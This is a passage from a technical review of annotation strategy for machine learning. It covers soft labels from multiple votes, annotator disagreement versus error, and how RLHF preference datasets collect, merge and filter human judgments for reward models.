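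Their other task was to name the types, such as "festival" and "ceremony", that describe a person or thing in a sentence. Two labels on some items again beat one label on more items, but each extra label was another correct type, so it added information about the item rather than a second opinion on the same question.

### Where extra votes stop helping

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how much a model improves with each increase in the number of votes per pair. The experiment used 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs, 2,179 of them for training. For each training pair, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes, turned them into a soft label, and trained DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter language model. The results are averaged over five training seeds, with five random draws of votes for each.

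Kohli scored the models in two ways. KL divergence measures how well the predicted shares match the human ones. *Entropy correlation* measures whether the model knows which items divide people. Entropy is a measure of how evenly votes spread over the answers:

$$H = -\sum_j h_j \log_2 h_j.$$

The entropy of the votes is 0 bits if everyone agrees, 0.37 for the 93–7 split on the headphones pair, and 1.31 if the votes split 62–25–13. The correlation between the model's entropy and people's entropy is high if the model's predictions have high entropy on the same items as people's votes.

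| Training labels | Judgments used | KL divergence | Share of gain | Entropy correlation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 100 votes | 217,900 | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| Shares from 3 votes | 6,537 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| Shares from 5 votes | 10,895 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| Shares from 10 votes | 21,790 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| Shares from 20 votes | 43,580 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
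| Shares from 50 votes | 108,950 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| Shares from 100 votes | 217,900 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

A model trained on the shares of three votes per item predicted people's answers better than one trained on the majority label from 100 votes. Going from three votes to ten more than tripled the number of judgments but lowered the KL divergence by only 0.01.

Entropy correlation took longer to level off because entropy is hard to estimate from a few votes. With three votes and three possible answers, an item's votes can split only 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so its entropy can take only three values. The entropy of three votes had a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the leading answer, which is easier to estimate.

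The same pattern appeared in 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Three votes gave 90% of the gain in KL divergence but 62% of the gain in entropy correlation.

Kohli also tested whether some of these gains were possible without collecting more votes. *Label smoothing* makes a model less confident by moving a fixed part of every label's weight to the other answers. The best setting achieved a little over half of the gain in KL divergence from full soft labels. No setting noticeably improved entropy correlation, because smoothing treats clear and ambiguous items alike. Adding a third of a vote to each of the three answers before calculating the shares worked better. With ten real votes per item, this brought KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 from 100 votes in that test.

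None of this made much difference to accuracy. The model trained on full vote shares matched the majority answer on 77.8% of test pairs, compared with 76.9% for the model trained on majority labels, and that gap could easily be due to chance. A buyer who only wants the most common answer has little reason to pay for a precise estimate of how the votes split.

The experiment used the same training pairs throughout and had no single-vote condition, so it doesn't show whether three votes on 2,179 pairs are better than one vote on 6,537. Kohli also used all 100 votes on the validation pairs to decide when to stop training, so a buyer with three votes on every pair might get somewhat less of the gain.

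### Spreading votes over a conversation

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* comes closer to the budget question. Two of its experiments use three of its four sets of conversations, the ones in which three annotators labeled the emotion in each utterance. In one experiment, the researchers hid one annotator's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. The table shows how much each revealed label multiplied the predicted probability of the hidden label, as a geometric average.

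| Dataset | First revealed vote | Second revealed vote |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 1.79 times | 1.25 times |
| M3ED | 1.78 times | 1.20 times |
| EmoWOZ | 1.20 times | 1.07 times |

The predictions used only the votes, not the words of the utterance. A model given the text would already have some of the information in the first vote, so that vote would probably improve its predictions less.

In the allocation experiment, the goal was instead to predict all three votes on the next utterance from votes on the current one. The researchers tried five budgets on each dataset, from an average of 0.5 to 2.5 votes per utterance. They compared spreading the votes as evenly as possible with putting three votes on some utterances and none on the rest. Spreading the votes evenly did better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. Its advantage was largest at medium budgets and shrank at 2.5 votes,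 where the two plans are nearly the same on most utterances.

This is what we would expect if each additional vote on an utterance helps less than the one before. But concentrating the votes on fewer utterances had a particular disadvantage in this test, because some predictions had to be made without any votes. A classifier trained on the labeled utterances could still make predictions for the unlabeled ones from their text.

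The researchers also trained a model to predict, from information available before annotation, where another vote would help most. Assigning votes by its predictions worked better than spreading them evenly at every budget on IEMOCAP and M3ED. On EmoWOZ it worked slightly worse, apparently because the available information hardly predicted where votes would help. Simpler rules that favored the most uncertain utterances gave no consistent improvement.

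### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement is "signal, not noise". One of their examples, which Uma and colleagues retell, is a sentence about kidney patients who developed a skin disease after receiving a contrast agent for medical scans. Annotators disagreed about whether to label the disease as caused by the agent or as a side effect of it, and experts couldn't consistently distinguish the two either. A majority vote would have hidden the overlap between the categories.

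Plank prefers the term "human label variation", because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all hold. She objects that merging labels allows only one belief per item, and that this restriction carries over to models and tests built on the merged labels. She urges dataset builders to publish every annotator's labels, at least for a small part of the data. Self-described perspectivists share this aim, especially for subjective tasks such as judging hate speech. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) adds that a "ground truth" built from Mechanical Turk workers' answers may not hold for another community.

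Other researchers want to resolve disagreement, either by merging labels or by discarding the items annotators disagree on. One reason is that many uses require a single answer. A moderator, for example, has to either remove a comment or leave it up. But that decision can be made after training, so it doesn't require merging labels beforehand. A website might want to remove a comment if 30% of readers would find it threatening. If it trains on vote shares, it can choose that threshold later, whereas majority labels fix it at 50%.

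A better reason is that a lot of disagreement is error. Uma and colleagues report that in Phrase Detectives, a collection of judgments about what pronouns and other phrases refer to, annotators disagreed on 64% of items, but ambiguity caused the disagreement in only about one in eight of those. In similar data from OntoNotes, ambiguity caused 31% of disagreements. Errors were common even among the ChaosNLI pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues re-annotated, which earlier annotators had disagreed about. On 38% of the pairs, at least one answer failed review by the annotators who had given it.

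If annotators' errors are treated as real disagreement, a model will learn to be uncertain about items that careful readers find clear. Suppose a tenth of annotators don't read the question and guess among three answers. The labels for an item with one obvious answer will then split about 93%, 3% and 3%. The entropy of that split is 0.42, slightly higher than for the headphones pair, which at least some people may have had a reason to read differently.

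Removing errors doesn't remove all the variation, though. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped every answer rejected by the annotator who gave it, the sentence pairs still had 1.5 acceptable answers on average. When they counted only answers that other annotators accepted, the average was 1.28. An earlier study with 50 annotators per item found real differences of interpretation on at least 20% of sentence pairs. Methods for resolving disagreement tend to hide such differences. When Kohli applied the Dawid–Skene method to 350 chatbot conversations with over 100 ratings each, it assigned more than 99% probability to a single answer on 98% of them, because it treated people who gave the less common answer as unreliable.

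Both sides are therefore right about some data, but the balance between error and ambiguity varies too much from task to task to assume that either one explains the disagreement.

### Telling error from ambiguity

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* defines label noise as a mismatch between the label an annotator enters and what she really thinks. One way to look for it is to ask her again. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators gave numerical ratings to ambiguous images, then rated them again five months later. Their new ratings correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with 0.67 between different annotators.

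If each rating combines a view everyone shares, a stable personal view and momentary variation, these correlations imply that the shared view accounts for roughly 67% of the variation in ratings, stable personal views for 12% and momentary variation for 21%. About a third of the disagreement would then reflect lasting differences between people. But a stable answer can still be wrong, since someone who misunderstood the instructions may make the same mistake every time.

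Asking annotators for reasons can expose such mistakes, as in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' review of explanations, but it doesn't always settle whether an answer is a mistake. In one item, the first statement is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the first makes the second false, but on review she rejected her own reasoning because a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of her three colleagues accepted that reasoning, so whether the answer counts as an error depends on whether she or the majority of her colleagues decides.

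A third person can also adjudicate, as in OntoNotes. If the adjudicator has to pick one answer, every other answer becomes an error by definition. Marking each answer as defensible or not is more informative because it allows the adjudicator to accept more than one.

Improving the instructions is another test, because it should reduce misunderstandings but not real ambiguity. Uma and colleagues describe a part-of-speech project in which annotators disagreed about whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective. Experts and non-experts disagreed about the same kinds of words, and more detailed guidelines didn't eliminate the hard cases.

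Careful checking is slow. The four annotators each spent about 41 hours writing and reviewing explanations for 500 pairs, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair. At that rate, a buyer could have 50 contested items checked in about 16 hours of combined work before deciding whether the rest need more votes, clearer instructions or neither.

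## How many judgments per comparison do reward-model datasets collect?

Most large preference datasets contain one human judgment per comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes this as typical of large-scale RLHF. Several smaller public datasets have three to five judgments per comparison, but their builders usually merge these into one label and drop the comparisons that annotators disagreed on most. The published data can therefore look much more consistent than the annotators were.

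### Datasets judged once

InstructGPT was one of the first general-purpose language models trained on preference comparisons. Most of those comparisons were judged by only one contractor each "for cost reasons", according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that repeated judgments could have shown where their roughly 40 contractors disagreed, and therefore where one model was unlikely to suit them all. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and the contractors made errors independently, their accuracy would be about 84%.

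*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected its helpful-and-harmless data during live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the whole dataset had about 162,000. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking, though at one stage about 20 people had supplied 80% of the data. They spot-checked workers' writing rather than selecting workers for agreement, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. When they measured agreement afterwards, workers and Anthropic researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

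For Llama 2, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times as many. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a procedure in which an annotator writes a prompt and then chooses between responses from two versions of the model. Meta chose pairs over other formats mainly to get as many different prompts as possible. The paper describes one annotator per comparison and gives no separate reason for using only one. A second judgment would have been fairly expensive, because the average comparison, including the conversation so far and both responses, is roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A second annotator would have to read all of it, while the first had written some of it. Meta also needed new comparisons every week to keep up with changes in the model during training.

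Meta had one annotator compare each pair of responses and rate how much better the chosen one was. These ratings help identify close calls. On Meta's helpfulness test set, its reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of pairs where the annotator rated the chosen response "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of pairs where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure.

Some developers use annotators' ratings of preference strength to decide which comparisons to keep. Anthropic dropped those with the weakest preferences. For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs in the top two of four strength levels, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is cheaper than checking whether several people agree, but it relies on one person's sense of how clear the choice was. It won't remove comparisons where the annotator is confidently wrong or has a strong preference that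 few others share.

### Many comparisons from one reading

OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore yielded somewhere between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. This saves a great deal of reading. To rank nine responses, a contractor has to read nine, while 36 separate comparisons would present her with 72.

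These comparisons are much less informative than the same number of separate judgments. In a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28. If the contractor mistakenly puts the best response last, she gets eight comparisons wrong, and a preference for long answers can affect all 36. Only one person judges each pair, so ranking isn't repeated labeling. It also doesn't test whether the contractor is consistent, since a ranking can't put A above B, B above C and C above A.

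The links between comparisons also caused overfitting. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response could be used in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example. The model then had to process each response only once, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved. The loss averages over the comparisons in a ranking, so a ranking of nine responses doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four.

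Another option is to rate each response on its own. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) did this in *HELPSTEER*, the first of several preference datasets from Nvidia. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses, four per prompt, for helpfulness and four other qualities. They argue that rating scales better than comparing pairs, because the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of pairs grows with its square. That is a good argument against showing annotators every pair separately, but ranking also avoids much of the extra reading. They don't explain why only one annotator rated each response, and they changed this in the next version.

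### Three rankings, four votes or two blind annotators

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged its conversations. The platform's settings required three rankings of the replies to a message. The builders' reason was that people's preferences vary too much to rely on one ranker. They merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs:

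1. For each pair of replies, count how many volunteers preferred each one.
2. Sort the winning preferences from strongest to weakest.
3. Accept them in that order, skipping any that would create a circle with those already accepted.
4. Read off the final ranking from the accepted preferences.

Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, and two prefer A to B, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. The merged ranking doesn't show that A beat B by only one vote. With just two replies, the method is the same as a majority vote.

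The builders told volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's guidelines, not by length or personal beliefs. These instructions probably removed some of the variation that the builders wanted to average out.

MultiPref has four judgments on each of about 10,000 pairs, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues count 227 annotators and 5,323 prompts in the dataset. If each annotator independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time, four votes would split evenly on about 15% of pairs. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that MultiPref's annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs, even after leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

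*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate procedure for a Chinese test set and training set. Annotators usually had five responses per prompt and compared them three at a time, in five overlapping groups: 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2. These groups cover all ten pairs, five of them twice. Different annotators handle different groups, so their judgments can contradict one another. When the judgments form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, an algorithm treats the responses involved as equally good. On the test set, the conflict rate between the original human judgments and the final rankings was 20% to 22%.

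Two annotators worked on each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. If they didn't, they discussed their differences based on the guidelines rather than their own taste, and passed unresolved cases to other teams. Because 90% agreement was a condition for accepting the work, it doesn't show how often two annotators would agree without discussion. Discussion can correct misreadings, but it also turns two independent opinions into one joint opinion.

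An annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day, enough for eight prompts. Covering the 3,260 prompts in the human-judged part of the training set once would take one person about 400 working days. Having a second annotator judge the same prompts would double the total labor.

### How HelpSteer selects its labels

For the second version of HelpSteer, Nvidia's researchers moved from one annotator per response to at least three. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, explain that initial explorations had shown agreement between annotators to be crucial for training. They also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two, to make the task less tiring. The procedure was as follows:

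1. Three annotators rate both responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities.
2. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than two points, two more annotators rate the response.
3. The builders keep the three annotations that agree most.
4. The company that supplied the annotators reviews the work and removes annotations from people it doesn't trust or who consistently disagree with others.
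5. The builders drop a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response still differ by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the data.

The final dataset has 10,681 pairs. On average, 3.41 people annotated each response. If every response had either three or five annotators, about a fifth had five. The builders and their supplier excluded about half the annotations at some stage. Since three annotations remained per response, they must have collected about six for each response they kept.

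Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added direct comparisons of the same kind of response pairs. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers left zero off the scale to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. They averaged the three closest scores and rounded the result to a whole number.

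| Scores | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Average 1.67, recorded as 2 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Spread of 4, dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average −0.33, rounded to 0, dropped |

The average of all four scores in the first row is 0.5, close to a tie, but the dataset records a clear preference for the second response. The rule on spread removed 10% of the comparisons, and 22% of the rest had an average that rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original comparisons.

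Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to a larger dataset of 40,476 comparisons. They recruited over 6,400 annotators, including people with science degrees, software engineers and speakers of 13 languages other than English. They argue that a wide spread of judgments suggests either that a task is too subjective or that some annotators missed something important. They dropped such comparisons either way, although only the second explanation involves an error. They published comparisons whose judgments averaged zero but didn't train reward models on them.

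### Why agreement looks so high after selection

The HelpSteer papers measure agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, in which a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 on the raw scores. The annotators' answers didn't change, but kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest scores and dropped comparisons with widely spread scores, and to 0.878 after they also dropped the zeros.

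Selection can produce perfect agreement even on meaningless labels. Suppose five people choose between two responses by tossing coins. At least three must choose the same response, so the three choices that agree most always match. If each person is instead right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the three selected choices still always match. The resulting label is right 94% of the time, the same as an ordinary majority vote of five, because three matching choices out of five are always a majority.

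Under the rules for HelpSteer2-Preference, the remaining annotators also never disagree about which response is better. Since the scale has no zero, three scores within two points of one another can differ in sign only if each is either 1 or −1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the researchers drop the pair. The final kappa is below 1 only because annotators disagree about how much better the preferred response is.

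Some of the increase in agreement is real, because selection favors clearer comparisons. Suppose half of all comparisons divide people 50–50 and the other half divide them 90–10, and a builder collects three votes on each comparison and keeps only those with unanimous votes. Before selection, two annotators agree 66% of the time. After selection, the recorded votes agree 100% of the time, but a new annotator would agree with them only about 80% of the time. About a quarter of the remaining comparisons would still divide people evenly. To measure agreement fairly, a builder could ask a new annotator to judge a sample of the comparisons that survived selection.

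Zhang and colleagues analyzed the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those on prompts the builders had dropped for high disagreement. They found a kappa of 0.389 and diverging preferences on 24% of pairs. This kappa isn't directly comparable with the published 0.791, because it measures agreement on the difference between two responses' ratings instead of on each rating. Among the disagreements they coded, which could have several causes, errors in the responses were a cause in 24% of those from HelpSteer2 and 14% of those from MultiPref. The preferred level of detail was a cause in 44% and 38%, respectively. Filtering by agreement therefore seems to remove many differences of taste along with the mistakes. They also released the individual judgments from both datasets, which the builders had previously published only in merged form.

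Dataset builders can also raise agreement without discarding judgments. HelpSteer2's kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 before the final filter, partly because the researchers clarified their guidelines, though they also removed unreliable annotators and outlying scores at this stage. Asking more specific questions can help too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

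### Repeated judgments from AI models

AI judges are cheap enough for small teams to collect repeated judgments. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, changing the order of the responses each time. The same 13,570 rankings could have covered five times as many prompts once each. Only 8.4% of the top responses came first in all five rankings. Devine suggests that GPT-4 is inconsistent when responses are about equally good, and that pairs of such responses teach a model little because training relies on a clear contrast. He scored each prompt by how well its five rankings agreed and made smaller training sets from the most consistent 75%, 50% and 25%.

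Repeated rankings from one model can't expose a stable bias, such as a preference for long answers, and a consistency filter may even favor pairs on which that bias is strong. Using several different models may work somewhat better, though earlier evidence showed that they share many errors. *RewardAnything* (2025) merges rankings from several models by finding the longest order that a minimum number of them share. If three models rank four responses A-B-C-D, A-C-B-D and B-A-C-D, all three agree on A-C-D, so the merged ranking omits B.

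Other builders use one AI judgment per comparison and check it against human judgments. *TaP* (2025) compares human and model annotators on 300 samples from a dataset labeled by a language model. People agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and different language models did so over 90% of the time. The models' higher agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. *TaP* leaves merging labels from several models to future work.

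Wen and colleagues combined human and GPT-4o judgments. GPT-4o compared every pair of responses to each of 27,861 prompts. Its judgments conflicted with the final rankings more often than people's did, at 26% to 32% on the test set. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the human comparisons and used it to filter GPT-4o's, which left 332,370 comparisons. This used the human judgments to check a much larger set, but any bias in the human judgments could also pass through the filter.

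### The datasets side by side

The agreement figures in this table are not comparable across rows, because the builders used different measures and often discarded data first.

| Dataset | Size | Judgments | Who judged | Agreement | Merged or discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 33,207 prompts, 4–9 responses each | Mostly 1 ranking | About 40 contractors | 73% | Rankings split into pairs |
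| Anthropic helpful and harmless | About 162,000 comparisons | 1, by the person chatting | Crowdworkers | 63% with researchers | Weakest preferences dropped |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 1, by the prompt's writer | Paid annotators | Higher for clearer preferences | Some safety comparisons dropped |
| OpenAssistant | 10,968 complete conversation trees | 3 rankings | Volunteers | – | Merged by ranked pairs |
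| HelpSteer | 37,120 responses | 1 rating | About 200 contractors | – | Low-quality ratings dropped |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs | 3–5 ratings per response | About 1,000 annotators | Kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end | Closest three kept, half of all annotations excluded |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 pairs | 3–5 | Paid annotators | Kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 at the end | Closest three averaged, wide spreads and zeros dropped |
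| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | 4 | 2 experts and 2 crowdworkers | Kappa 0.268 | Majority vote |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | 3–5 | Over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | Kappa 0.890 after selection | Closest three averaged, wide spreads dropped |
| CHEEMS, human part | 37,618 comparisons | 2 annotators, overlapping groups | 29 professionals | 90% required | Discussion, contradictions become ties |
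| Devine's dataset | 2,714 prompts, 7 responses each | 5 rankings | GPT-4 | 8.4% of top responses always first | Least consistent prompts dropped in some versions |

The number of comparisons in a dataset can be a poor guide to how much human work it took. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps three scores per comparison, so it contains about 121,000 judgments, not counting those its builders discarded. Anthropic's 2022 dataset has four times as many comparisons but only about a third more judgments. Each HelpSteer3 judgment probably also took longer, because annotators had to write a sentence or two explaining their choice and many needed specialist knowledge.

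## Does judging comparisons more than once make a better reward model?

A limited search found no experiment that tests this directly. Such an experiment would collect either one or three human votes per pair of responses under the same fixed budget, then compare the resulting reward models or the policies (the models trained on the reward models' scores). The indirect evidence mostly favors labeling new pairs, but it also suggests that repeated votes have uses that a single reward score can't capture.

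### Why annotators split

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a split vote means that the two responses have similar rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) offers an interpretation in which every response has a true reward, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under this interpretation, all the randomness comes from who judges the pair, and the same person would always give the same answer.

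People are less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response on 68% of the pairs. The figure was 73.9% (34 of 46) where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. The study is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The scale also included "about the same", so a slight preference that became a tie presumably counted as a change.

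Annotators may split because the responses are about equally good, because some annotators weren't paying attention, or because they want different things. Often even several votes from different people can't distinguish these cases. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model a user who prefers a response with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where p is the share of the whole population that prefers it and η is the user's attentiveness. A fully attentive user (η = 1) with p = 0.6 chooses the response 60% of the time. So does a user with η = 0.2 when everyone would prefer it on careful reading. Votes alone look the same in both cases, however many the buyer collects.

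Other measurements are more useful for finding the reason:

| Reason for the split | Ask the same person again | Give annotators more time or help |
|---|---|---|
| Responses about equally good | Answer often changes | Still split |
| Annotators inattentive | Answer often changes | Votes move toward one response |
| Annotators want different things | Answer usually stays the same | Still split |

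Cai and Li's own solution doesn't require judging any comparison more than once. They generate the two responses with models of unequal strength, so attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often than careless users do. Once each user has voted enough times, the developer can estimate who is attentive and train only on those users' choices.

### What a repeat adds

A typical preference dataset compares each response only once, whereas Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, had over 26,000 comparisons per model when Sun and colleagues described it. One comparison per response can be enough for a reward model because it predicts scores from features of the text instead of estimating a separate score for every response. A vote on one pair therefore also helps to score other responses with similar features.

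The simplest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information that a set of comparisons provides about the weights:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

Here d is the list of differences between the two responses' features, and p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. The inverse of this matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights. A second vote on the same pair adds the same matrix again, which makes the estimate more precise in only one direction, whereas a new pair usually adds information in a new direction.

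Suppose the two features are length and number of errors, and every p is close to one half. Three votes on a pair that differs only in length give a variance of 1.33 for the length weight and no information about errors. One vote on each of three pairs, one differing in length, one in errors and one in both, gives a variance of 2.67 for each weight, so the length weight is measured half as precisely but the error weight is measured too.

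If the pairs are a random sample and far outnumber the features, the difference disappears, as it did for classifiers trained on separate labels. But reward models have many features. The last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096, and 4,000 pairs can't determine that many weights however many people judge each pair. Many of those weights probably matter little, so it's hard to predict how much covering fewer pairs would hurt the reward model. As in classification, new pairs are also better when the model of the annotators is wrong.

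The formula also shows which pairs are worth judging. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for 90–10 and about 0.01 for 99–1. Shen and colleagues compare the last case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. A close contest between two nearly identical responses also reveals little, because d is almost zero. The best pairs differ in several ways that roughly cancel out. In tests with two datasets and three language models, the two most reliable selection methods came from classical experimental design, which looks for this combination.

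Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, apply the same idea to the final policy. They generate many cheap responses to each prompt and pay people to judge only the most informative pairs. The policy learns directly from these comparisons, without a separate reward model. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the policy's performance through a single information matrix. Their selection method needed fewer votes than common alternatives on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Their theory allows a pair to be repeated, so it doesn't rule out judging a few very informative pairs more than once.

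Choosing more varied responses can also make labels more accurate, as a majority vote does. In a model like the one Sun and colleagues use, a single judgment picks the truly better response 67.5% of the time if reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% of the time if it is 2. With a standard deviation of 1, the majority of three votes would be right at most 75% of the time. Doubling the spread therefore improves the labels more than tripling the votes does, provided the developer can get such responses without moving too far from what the current model produces.

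### When annotators miss the difference

A close vote can hide a large difference in quality. One response may contain a subtle error that few annotators notice, and Bradley–Terry then treats the pair as nearly equal. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true reward gap by an attention factor β before it affects the vote. The information in one vote about the true gap becomes

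$$\beta^2 p(1-p),$$

so halving attention cuts the information in a nearly even vote to about a quarter.

When annotators are inattentive, it therefore takes many more votes to identify the better response. By Xing's formula, keeping the chance of error to at most 10% takes at least 3 votes if attention times the true gap is 1, at least 11 if the product is 0.5, and at least 257 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of votes is enough. Xing concludes that fewer attentive judgments can be worth much more than many inattentive ones. This supports giving annotators more time or better tools, but it doesn't compare repeated votes with labeling new pairs.

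Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank responses wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example based on Xing's, A is the best of three responses and C the worst. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their total wins when every pair comes up equally often. A's winning shares total 1.20 and B's total 1.28, so the model ranks B first, and collecting more single votes on these pairs would not change that.

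Repeated votes can help here if the buyer merges them. With a majority vote of three, A's total rises to 1.29 and B's to 1.31, so A still ranks below B. With a vote of five, A reaches 1.36 and B stays at 1.31, so the model ranks them correctly. As in Cheng and Duchi's ranking example, merging judgments fixes an error that more data would not.

It isn't clear how often this happens. Xing searched 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes for circular patterns that no single set of scores can explain. These patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The excess was statistically significant but small, and may come from pooling votes across people and prompts rather than from inattention.

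### One vote or four on the same data

The closest thing to a fixed-budget test uses MultiPref, which has four votes on each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on it with their ResponseRank method, which tries to learn how strong each preference is:

1. Group comparisons for which some signal of strength is comparable, such as one annotator's response times.
2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, and put an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom.
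3. Train the reward model so that its predicted gaps reproduce this order.

ResponseRank was meant to capture the strength of preferences without buying more votes. With only one comparison in a group, it is the same as ordinary Bradley–Terry training. In simulations where quicker answers meant stronger preferences, it matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. With real response times, it scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on new material. That was lower than both Bradley–Terry (52.6%) and ResponseRank with random strengths (47.7%). The response times came from MultiPref, whose annotators also had to explain their choices, so the times covered more than the decision itself. Asking annotators whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points.

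Agreement among the four annotators did help, raising the score to 55.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this version needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry. But because each pair had four votes, it needed about 2.8 times as many judgments.

They don't compare similar budgets themselves, but their results for smaller training sets allow a rough comparison. In the table, the single-vote rows use Bradley–Terry training. The four-vote rows use ResponseRank, which takes the direction of each preference from one random vote and its strength from all four.

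| Votes used | Budget | RewardBench 2 | MultiPref test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on every pair | 100% | 52.6% | 70.9% |
| Four on 30% of pairs | 120% | 41.2% | 75.0% |
| Four on 20% of pairs | 80% | 37.7% | 74.5% |
| One on 30% of pairs | 30% | 40.8% | 71.6% |
| One on 20% of pairs | 20% | 37.7% | 71.9% |

On RewardBench 2, judging new pairs helped far more than judging the same pairs again. Collecting three more votes on the same pairs added at most 0.4 points, while judging the remaining pairs once each added 12 to 15. Part of that gain comes from longer training, since every model made three passes through its data and a larger dataset meant more updates. With 20% or 30% of the pairs, the third pass alone raised the single-vote score by 4 to 5 points, so training longer on these smaller sets might have closed some of the gap.

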